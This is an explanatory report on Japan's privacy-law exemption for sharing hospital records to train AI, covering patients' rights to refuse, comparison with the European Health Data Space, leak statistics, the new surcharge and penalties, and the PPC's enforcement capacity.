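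The revision did not adapt the guidelines to the exemption. Two task forces of the joint meeting will do that work, and the first met on 30 October. The health ministry published that task force's papers, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Medical Research Ethics Guidelines* (2026) describes in detail. One task force will consider consent procedures in light of Act No. 56, along with several definitions. The other will deal with biobanks, which store samples for research, and the academic research exception.

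The definition of "existing" records matters for AI. Under the guidelines, records count as existing if the hospital made them before the research plan, or afterwards for another purpose, such as treatment. The ministry's paper points out a difficulty with ordinary care. If a hospital already expects to use a patient's results for research when it collects them, someone could explain the study to the patient then. Others argue that records should count as existing unless the hospital collects something extra for the research. The ministry suggested basing the consent procedure, as far as possible, on what the hospital collects rather than when.

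A hospital might agree to send every new chest scan to a developer for the next five years. Under the present definition, it could treat each scan as existing information, because the doctor ordered it for treatment. If the task force decided that scans no longer count as existing when research use is expected, the hospital might have to tell patients about that use before scanning them. A leaflet at reception would be an easy way to do this, and fairer than relying on patients to find a web page. It would not help with the ten years of scans already in the archive.

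The task force is also considering whether to define "opt-out". The ministries use the term in their explanatory guidance, but the guidelines themselves do not define it. Members of the joint meeting worried about confusion with the APPI's opt-out procedure, which does not cover medical history. A different word might help, because a patient who reads that there is "no opt-out for medical records" could conclude that she has no right to refuse research.

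The ministries will discuss the effects of the APPI amendment once there is enough detail, but the published papers give no date for the next meeting. The ministries may need the PPC's rules first, in which case hospitals could have the APPI rules some months before the matching ethics rules.

### What a patient can do

Even a patient who finds her hospital's public notice may not learn whether a company has her records. She might learn from a good notice that the project uses chest scans from 2018 to 2025, but not whether it uses hers.

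If the patient objects, she will normally need one of the legal grounds in Article 35 of the APPI to make the hospital or the company stop using or sharing her data. One ground is that either has broken certain rules, for example by providing her data unlawfully or using them for another purpose. She can also rely on Article 35 if the company no longer needs the data, if a serious leak has occurred, or if the handling is otherwise likely to harm her rights or legitimate interests.

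For a patient whose records are being used lawfully, likely harm is the most promising ground for asking a business to stop. A woman hiding from a violent former partner who works for the developer would have a strong case. A patient who only dislikes the idea of a company reading her file would probably fail, because the exemption is based on the assumption that this use carries little risk. A business can refuse even a justified request if stopping would be very expensive or otherwise difficult, but it must then protect the patient's interests in another way.

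A request also becomes harder to carry out once a hospital has removed names. If the company knows a patient's record only as K7Q2, it cannot find her file unless the hospital tells it which code is hers. The hospital would have to keep the list linking names to codes and pass on her request without revealing more than necessary. Alliance members raised a similar problem with facial data, since a shop must match a person's face against its database in order to delete it. The government answered that the shop could use the matching only for the deletion. The PPC could apply the same limit to coded medical records.

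Under the exemption, a hospital may still do more than the law requires. It could publish the notice a few months before the transfer, put a copy in the waiting room, and leave out the records of anyone who objects. If the refusal rate were as low as J-MIMO's, the developer would lose very little data. These steps would also help the hospital's doctors show that they had acted reasonably.

### How Europe handles refusal

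The European Health Data Space, an EU law that entered into force in March 2025, gives patients a clearer right to refuse the use of their health data for research and other secondary purposes. Under Article 71, people can refuse at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Each country must provide an accessible way to do this. Most of the law's rules on secondary use will apply from March 2029.

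A refusal does not affect permits that the authorities have already issued, and it works only if someone can still identify the person in the dataset. A country may also let public bodies use the data of people who refused, for certain important purposes and under strict conditions, if those bodies can't get the information another way. A company training a commercial product could not use that exception on its own behalf.

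| | Statistical exemption | Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a patient finds out | Public notice | Individual notice | Public information about permits |
| Can an adult refuse without a reason? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks the recipient or project? | The hospital and the company | The state and the operator | A public body that issues permits |
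| Must a hospital supply data? | No | No | Yes, with some exceptions |

Europe combines the patient's right with a duty on hospitals. According to the Cabinet Office's reference materials of 31 August 2026, holders must supply 17 categories of data when a public access body asks for them, though individuals and very small businesses are exempt. The categories include electronic records, data from medical devices and information from wellness apps. The duty applies to genomes and a few other categories two years later than to the rest. Training AI is a permitted purpose, but users work in a secure environment and receive pseudonymised data only if anonymised data is not sufficient.

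A European developer can therefore expect to get data from hospitals that would rather keep them, while a patient can still withdraw. Under Japan's exemption, a hospital can refuse to share its records, but a patient usually can't stop it from sharing them. The caution of Kuroda's hospital might protect its patients well, but patients at a hospital that needs money would depend on how carefully its managers chose their partners.

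The Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act gives patients individual notice, which the European law does not require for each project. But a patient treated at three hospitals may have to refuse three times, because no common number links her records. *Patient Identifiers* (2026), by members of a Cabinet Office study group, describes this problem and says that an effective refusal system needs a shared identifier. Some members wanted to use My Number, the national identity number, but others thought it too dangerous because someone who misused it could find a person's entire medical history.

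### The medical data law Japan is planning

The same study group has been discussing a broader law on medical data since September 2025. Its members include several people from the debate over the exemption, among them Kuroda, Joji Shishido, Kazuhiko Ohe and the Japan Medical Association's Kimiyuki Nagashima, according to the Cabinet Office's June 2026 status report. Keidanren, the drug makers and the national federation of cancer patient groups also have seats.

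In its interim report of January 2026, the group supported examining a move away from consent at the time of data collection and towards a review of each proposed use. It also wanted continuing discussion with patients and doctors, and common identifiers so that researchers could link records from different databases. Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer, described the plan as a Japanese counterpart to the European Health Data Space in *The Second Three-Yearly Review of the Privacy Law and the Current State of Data-Use Legislation* (2026). He distinguished it from the more general legislation the government was then preparing for the Diet.

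Keidanren says a single law is needed because each database now has its own purpose, legal basis and ethics rules. In its slides for the March hearing, it complained that anyone combining databases has to arrange consent, ethics review and contracts separately each time. The exemption removes the need for consent in some of these projects, but not the need for ethics review or contracts.

Several ideas before the study group would close gaps in the current system. The Cabinet Office has asked members to consider:

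- covering income, employment and other influences on health
- allowing use of records of people who died before notification, unless their families object
- letting certified operators provide genomes and identifiable images without processing them, in a secure environment, unless the patient or family objects

The proposal on genomes makes it more obvious that the rules are stricter for certified operators than for uncertified companies. Under the planned law, a researcher could work on an unprocessed genome only within a certified operator's secure system, and the patient could refuse. Under the exemption, a hospital could in principle send the same genome to an uncertified company's own computers to train a general model, and the patient would have no general right to refuse. The government will find it difficult to explain why the stricter conditions are necessary only when a certified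 operator is involved.

The group has not settled whether hospitals must supply data. *Methods of Collecting Medical Information* (2026) records a proposal to make supply compulsory in principle, following Europe's example, and warnings that doctors are already too busy. Members also noted that European data holders can charge users for the cost of supplying data. Similar payments might persuade more Japanese hospitals to take part voluntarily. Separately, under the Cabinet's regulatory reform plan of 21 July 2026, the health ministry is to consider legislation for collecting standardised electronic records from all medical institutions, perhaps starting with hospitals of certain sizes.

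Progress has been slower than supporters hoped. The study group had planned to organise its conclusions by the summer of 2026, but in May members of the regulatory reform working group wrote that the debate over the legislation was unfinished. When the study group met on 31 August, the Cabinet Office was still asking it about the law's basic aims and principles. One principle in the issues paper for that meeting was that secondary users should handle only the minimum data their purpose requires, after any necessary processing. There was no bill, and the group had yet to return to compulsion, identifiers, patients' rights and cost.

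The drafters will also have to decide whether the exemption should still cover medical records. If it does, and the new law gives patients a right to refuse, a company training a general model could use the exemption to get around refusals. If the new law instead becomes the only route for using identifiable medical records, hospitals may spend money preparing for an exemption they can use for only a few years. The Diet could choose the second course and keep the exemption elsewhere, since the APPI sets only a minimum for all sectors.

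## Leaks, misuse and penalties

When a hospital shares records with a company under the exemption, neither has to ask the patients first. Patients rely on both to keep the records safe and use them only for the published purpose, so their protection depends on how well these duties are enforced. The amendment adds new penalties, but they do not cover the security failures behind many large leaks.

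### How patient records leak

A business must report to the PPC any leak that includes sensitive information, could cause financial loss, may result from wrongdoing or affects more than 1,000 people. A hospital therefore has to report a leak of even one patient's medical history. In the year to March 2026, private organisations and government bodies reported 19,417 leaks, the second-highest total on record, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026).

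Private organisations accounted for 17,139 of these. Watanabe and Koshida (2026), in *Report on the PPC's Annual Report for Fiscal 2025*, found that 10,603 of them, or 61.9%, included sensitive information. Hospitals' share must be lower, because schools, insurers and employers also hold health records, and sensitive information also includes criminal records and beliefs. The PPC's figures do not show how many came from hospitals.

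About 94% of leaks affected no more than 1,000 people, and 77% of those reported directly to the PPC involved only paper. The most common cause was handing a document to the wrong person (6,072 cases), followed by sending one to the wrong address (2,889). One medical centre described a typical case in its *Notice on a Document Handed to the Wrong Patient* (2025). A clerk put one patient's appointment slip into another's file without checking the name, then gave it to the second patient. The slip showed the first patient's name, number and treatment details.

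Patients can learn little about the exemption's risk from leaks of this kind, because companies will receive electronic files. Unauthorised access caused at least 1,256 of the leaks, far fewer than misdirected paper did, but a single break-in can expose a whole database. Only 121 of the year's leaks affected more than 50,000 people. If an intruder stole the 60,000 chest scans in the earlier example, the leak could be among the largest 1%.

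Recent medical cases show several ways in which electronic records escape:

- Two medical institutions in Hokkaido paid a waste company to destroy old hard disks, but more than 30 reached the second-hand market. The disks exposed about 187,000 patients and staff, and as many as 510,000 may be at risk, Xinhua (2026) reported in *Data Leak at Medical Institutions in Hokkaido*, citing the broadcaster NHK.
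- Ransomware, which locks or steals files for ransom, hit an administrative storage system at Saga University in September 2026. The university could not rule out a leak of patients' departments and diagnoses, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. It was still counting the patients, but about 80,000 students, staff and others were also affected.
- Saitama Citizens Medical Center lost a storage device holding about 200 images of operations and specimens, labelled with patient numbers. It had no password, according to Mimura (2026), in *Saitama Citizens Medical Center Loses Device Holding Surgical Images*.
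- A breach at Medical Note, a company that handles online bookings for hospitals, disrupted appointments and may have exposed patient data, Lojo (2026) reported in *Medical Note Breach Disrupts Hospital Bookings in Japan*.

The Hokkaido case is the most relevant to the exemption. A company that receives hospital records must delete them once it no longer needs them for its work, and the hospital will usually have to trust that it has. The two institutions in Hokkaido also thought their records were gone, but someone who bought a disk online found medical files on it.

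### The PPC's warning of 7 October

Leaks through hacking rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PPC received 166 reports of them in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to its *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* (2026). Those reports covered about 260 million people, more than twice Japan's population. The total counts some people several times, partly because a business and its contractor may both report the same leak.

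On 7 October the PPC published a warning to businesses, *Response in Light of Large-Scale Leaks* (2026). The warning previewed security advice that the PPC had planned to introduce in April 2027, including strengthening login checks, monitoring computer logs, promptly fixing known flaws and isolating affected systems after a break-in. Mimura (2026) summarises these measures in *PPC Issues Warning after Large-Scale Leaks*.

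The large leaks in the news that week were at consumer businesses, not medical bodies. INTERNET Watch (2026) covered the warning in *PPC Alerts Businesses after Large-Scale Leaks* and also reported leaks or suspected leaks at the railway company JR East, the travel site skyticket, the karaoke company Daiichikosho and the bookshop chain Bookoff. The PPC's count does not separate medical bodies from other businesses, so some of the 830 reports may have come from hospitals. Medical data was also affected that autumn, in the incidents at Saga University and Medical Note.

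Leaks often have mundane causes. In earlier cases, the PPC found businesses that had not fixed known flaws in their remote-access equipment, had used easily guessed passwords, or had set up a database so that outsiders could reach it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun also reports that some had not removed access rights when staff moved or left. The PPC's draft advice on these failures offers examples of good practice but no new duties. The PPC is considering similar changes to its guidelines for medicine.

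### What the surcharge covers

Until now, a business that broke the privacy law could stop when the PPC told it to and keep the money it had made. The surcharge is meant to take that money away. According to Watanabe, it covers four kinds of violation:

- using data improperly, for example by supplying it to someone likely to break the law with it
- obtaining data by deception or other improper means
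- giving data to a third party without consent or another legal basis
- breaking the terms of the statistical exemption, for example by selling the records or using them for another profitable purpose

The PPC can order a surcharge only if the violation concerns more than 1,000 people, the harm to their rights is not minor, and the business failed to take due care to prevent it. The care required will depend on the size of the business and the type and amount of data. The surcharge will not apply to anything done before the main provisions take effect.

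The penalty is based on what the business gained from the violation, or was paid to stop it, not on its turnover. The PPC must increase it for repeat offenders and reduce it for businesses that report themselves. It may be hard to determine how much of a company's income came from a violation. For example, a company that secretly used hospital records to improve its advertising would have no invoice showing the records' value.

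### A sale and a break-in

Suppose the company with the 60,000 chest scans sells them to a data broker for ¥30 million. The sale breaks the terms of the exemption and concerns far more than 1,000 people. If the managers approved it, the company could hardly claim to have taken due care. The PPC could order the company to pay a surcharge based on the ¥30 million.

A company certain to be caught would gain nothing from the sale. But if the PPC caught only one seller in four, sellers would keep an average of ¥22.5 million per sale after the surcharge. At that detection rate, the surcharge would have to be four times the gain to remove the profit. The EU's GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious violations.

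The managers might also commit a crime. The amendment doubles the maximum penalty for supplying or stealing personal data for improper gain, to two years' imprisonment or a fine of ¥1 million. It extends the offence to people who act to harm someone, such as an employee who leaks a colleague's diagnosis out of spite. It also makes it an offence to obtain personal data by deception, violence, threats or breaking into someone's systems, if the aim is improper gain or harm.

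Suppose instead that the company never sells anything, but leaves a known flaw in its remote-access system unrepaired for a year, and an intruder copies all 60,000 scans with the patients' names. The patients may be worse off than after the sale, because nobody knows who has the files. Yet the PPC cannot order a surcharge, because the Diet did not include breaches of the duty to keep data secure in the list of violations that carry one.

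The company would still have to report the leak and, in most cases, tell the patients. The PPC could order it to improve its security, and under the amendment could also order it to notify patients or take other steps to protect them. Disobeying an order is a crime. But the company would keep any money it had saved by neglecting security.

Small changes to these two cases alter the result. The assessments below apply the conditions that Watanabe describes.

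| What happens | Can the PPC order a surcharge? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the records of 800 patients with a rare disease | No, because fewer than 1,001 people are involved |
| One employee secretly sells all the records and keeps the money | Probably not, if the company took due care; the employee could be prosecuted |
| The company uses the records to advertise to patients | Yes, if it profits and the other conditions are met |
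| A waste company loses the disks it was paid to destroy | No, if the cause was carelessness |

The first row matters for medical AI because many of the datasets developers most want are small. The records of 800 people with a rare disease are easier to trace to individuals than 60,000 ordinary chest scans, and selling them could do each patient more harm. The last row shows a weakness in basing the amount on gain. A company that deliberately resold 30 disks might gain only the price of 30 used disks, however many patients' records they held.

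In a case between misuse and a security failure, a company might follow the rules, but someone might later show that its model reveals details of a patient with an unusual illness. The government told the Diet that this would not automatically break the exemption or lead to a surcharge if the company had taken the necessary and reasonable technical measures. That is fair to careful developers, but the patient would receive nothing from a surcharge even if one were imposed.

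### The government's "small start"

Katsuya Uga, the information law scholar who supports the exemption's purpose, thinks the surcharge is too narrow. In his BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, he describes a company that spends far too little on security, undercuts its competitors and then leaks personal data. It keeps the profit from its neglect, which he thinks must seem strange to competitors that paid for proper security.

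He also considers the amount mild compared with penalties in the EU and China, where the maximum depends on turnover. He notes that authorities there often impose much less than the maximum, but a company has to plan for the worst case. Under Japan's system, a company would usually lose at most what it gained.

The government replied that it had to make a "small start" because the privacy law had never had a surcharge before. It promised to reconsider the surcharge amount and the violations that trigger it during the three-yearly review set out in the amendment's supplementary provisions. The upper house committee also asked the government to keep studying both, including the conditions that limit which violations count.

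Caution about imposing surcharges for break-ins is reasonable, because almost any hacked organisation could have done something better, and a small hospital facing a large surcharge after every break-in might hesitate to report one. The Diet could have addressed these concerns by limiting the surcharge to gross neglect, such as ignoring a published security flaw for a year. The requirement of due care would have protected organisations that were merely unlucky.

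If the main provisions take effect in July 2028, the next review would be due around 2031. The previous one began in November 2023, and the resulting rules may not take effect until July 2028. At that pace, a surcharge for poor security might not apply until the mid-2030s, unless the Diet acts sooner.

The government plans to judge the system partly by the number of public notices and the number of recommendations and orders the PPC issues. These figures could be misleading, since few orders might mean either that companies obey the rules or that the PPC rarely catches violations.

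### When the company lied to the hospital

Upper house members asked about a case where a company assures a hospital that it will only train a general model, the hospital believes it, and the company instead builds profiles of individual patients. The government said the PPC would judge each case on its facts. A hospital that had taken due care would very likely avoid a surcharge, but one that had simply accepted the company's explanation could face one.

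Watanabe recommends that the hospital get a written statement from the company of what it will make, which data it needs and how it protects the data, and keep a record of how the hospital assessed the statement. The contract should limit how the company uses the data, give the hospital a right to audit and allow it to end the arrangement. After the transfer, the hospital should check from time to time that the company's work still matches the public notice.

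A hospital could do most of this without special expertise. If a company says it is training a tumour detector but asks for patients' telephone numbers, the hospital should ask why. Checking what happens inside the company's computers is much harder, and a small hospital might need to pay an outside specialist or share one with other hospitals.

The surcharge may be a small threat to the hospital. If the company paid ¥2 million for the scans, that sum would be the obvious starting point for calculating the hospital's gain. If the hospital supplied them free, it may have gained nothing that the PPC could take. The greater risks would be an order from the PPC, complaints against its doctors for breaching their duty of confidentiality, and the loss of its patients' trust.

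The company that lied would be in a worse position, because the surcharge covers obtaining data by deception. The people responsible could also be prosecuted under the new offence if they acted for improper gain.

In May 2025 the PPC issued an emergency order to Business Planning, a name-list broker that had supplied personal information while aware that the recipient might use it illegally. This put the people on the list at risk of being contacted by fraud gangs. A hospital dealing with an AI developer is in a very different position, but the case shows that a supplier cannot rely on paperwork when it has reason to suspect the recipient.

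### Companies outside Japan

A hospital that sends records abroad under the exemption must hold the foreign company to the PPC's data protection standards and publish information about the arrangement that patients would otherwise have to ask for. The PPC can enforce these rules mainly through the hospital, and its power over the foreign company is less certain. The 2023 warning to OpenAI shows that the PPC can address a foreign developer directly, and the upper house committee asked the PPC to monitor foreign companies' notices and demand reports from them. But a company can ignore a warning with little consequence, and Japanese officials cannot simply seize money held in another country. If a foreign company sold hospital records and had no office, bank account or other assets in Japan, the PPC might order a surcharge and never collect it.

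The problem is greatest with small or short-lived foreign companies, because a large one with Japanese customers has a business to protect. A hospital could reduce the risk by dealing only with a company's Japanese subsidiary, or by letting the developer train its model on computers in Japan that the hospital controls. The law requires neither. The second is safer, because the records stay under the hospital's control even if the company disappears.

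### Patients must sue alone

The PPC had considered letting approved consumer groups sue on behalf of people whose data a business had misused. Business groups objected, and the government dropped the idea. Patients can still sue individually, but few will find it worthwhile. If each of 60,000 patients could claim ¥30,000 for a leak, their claims would total ¥1.8 billion, yet a single patient would probably spend more than ¥30,000 on a lawyer.

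Business groups feared many unjustified lawsuits. Uga answers with figures from similar laws. People bring fewer than 20 cases a year on average under the law on access to government documents. Consumer groups ask courts to stop unlawful business practices about five times a year. About once a year, they use a separate procedure for collective claims, and its critics complain that groups use it too little.

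These figures are good evidence that there would not be a large number of cases. They also suggest that collective lawsuits would have helped only in the largest leaks, because consumer groups have limited money and staff. Still, unlike the surcharge, the possibility of a single ¥1.8 billion claim would give a company a financial reason to protect its records.

### Can the PPC police the exemption?

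Uga's other argument for collective lawsuits is that the PPC is too small to catch every violation. It had 237 staff posts on 31 March 2026 and a budget of about ¥4.07 billion for the year, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal 2025* (2026). Its staff supervise businesses and public bodies throughout Japan, as well as the national identity number system. Private-sector leak reports alone came to about 72 per post that year, although other ministries handle some of them.

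| Action towards businesses | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal demands for reports | 148 | 19 |
| On-site inspections | 47 | 148 |
| Guidance and advice | 395 | 455 |
| Recommendations | 1 | 2 |
| Orders | 0 | 1 |

Watanabe and Koshida explain that other ministries carried out most of the additional inspections. The only order went to Business Planning. Uga says it was the first emergency order since the system began more than 20 years earlier.

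Uga blames the old law more than the PPC. Under that law, the PPC could normally issue an order only after a business had ignored a recommendation without good reason, and only if serious harm to people's rights was imminent. The amendment loosens the conditions for both ordinary and emergency orders. The PPC will be able to issue an ordinary order when there is a risk of serious harm, and an emergency order, which needs no earlier recommendation, once the harm is imminent. Uga considers these stronger powers the best part of the package, and calls them a first step.

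He would have gone further and ended the general practice of making a recommendation first, because nobody can fully erase personal data once it has spread online. The amendment also lets the PPC ask cloud companies and search services to help stop a violation by one of their customers, but he thinks the PPC should be able to order them to help. He expects little from the tougher criminal penalties, because police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime and seldom pursue breaches of administrative law. He had hoped the surcharge would fill that gap.

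Two critics quoted earlier, Joji Shishido and Fumio Shimpo, were among the PPC's nine members in March 2026. Shishido has called for controls at suitable points in AI training, and Shimpo objected to the old treatment of private hospitals.

The PPC may find medical transfers easier to police than the overall figures suggest. If one in 20 of Japan's roughly 8,000 hospitals used the exemption once a year, the PPC would receive about 400 notices, which a small team could read. Checking whether companies were doing what the notices described would be harder. The government rejected advance review and compulsory outside audits, so the PPC will have to choose which companies to inspect, and it may have no reason to inspect one that misuses records quietly.
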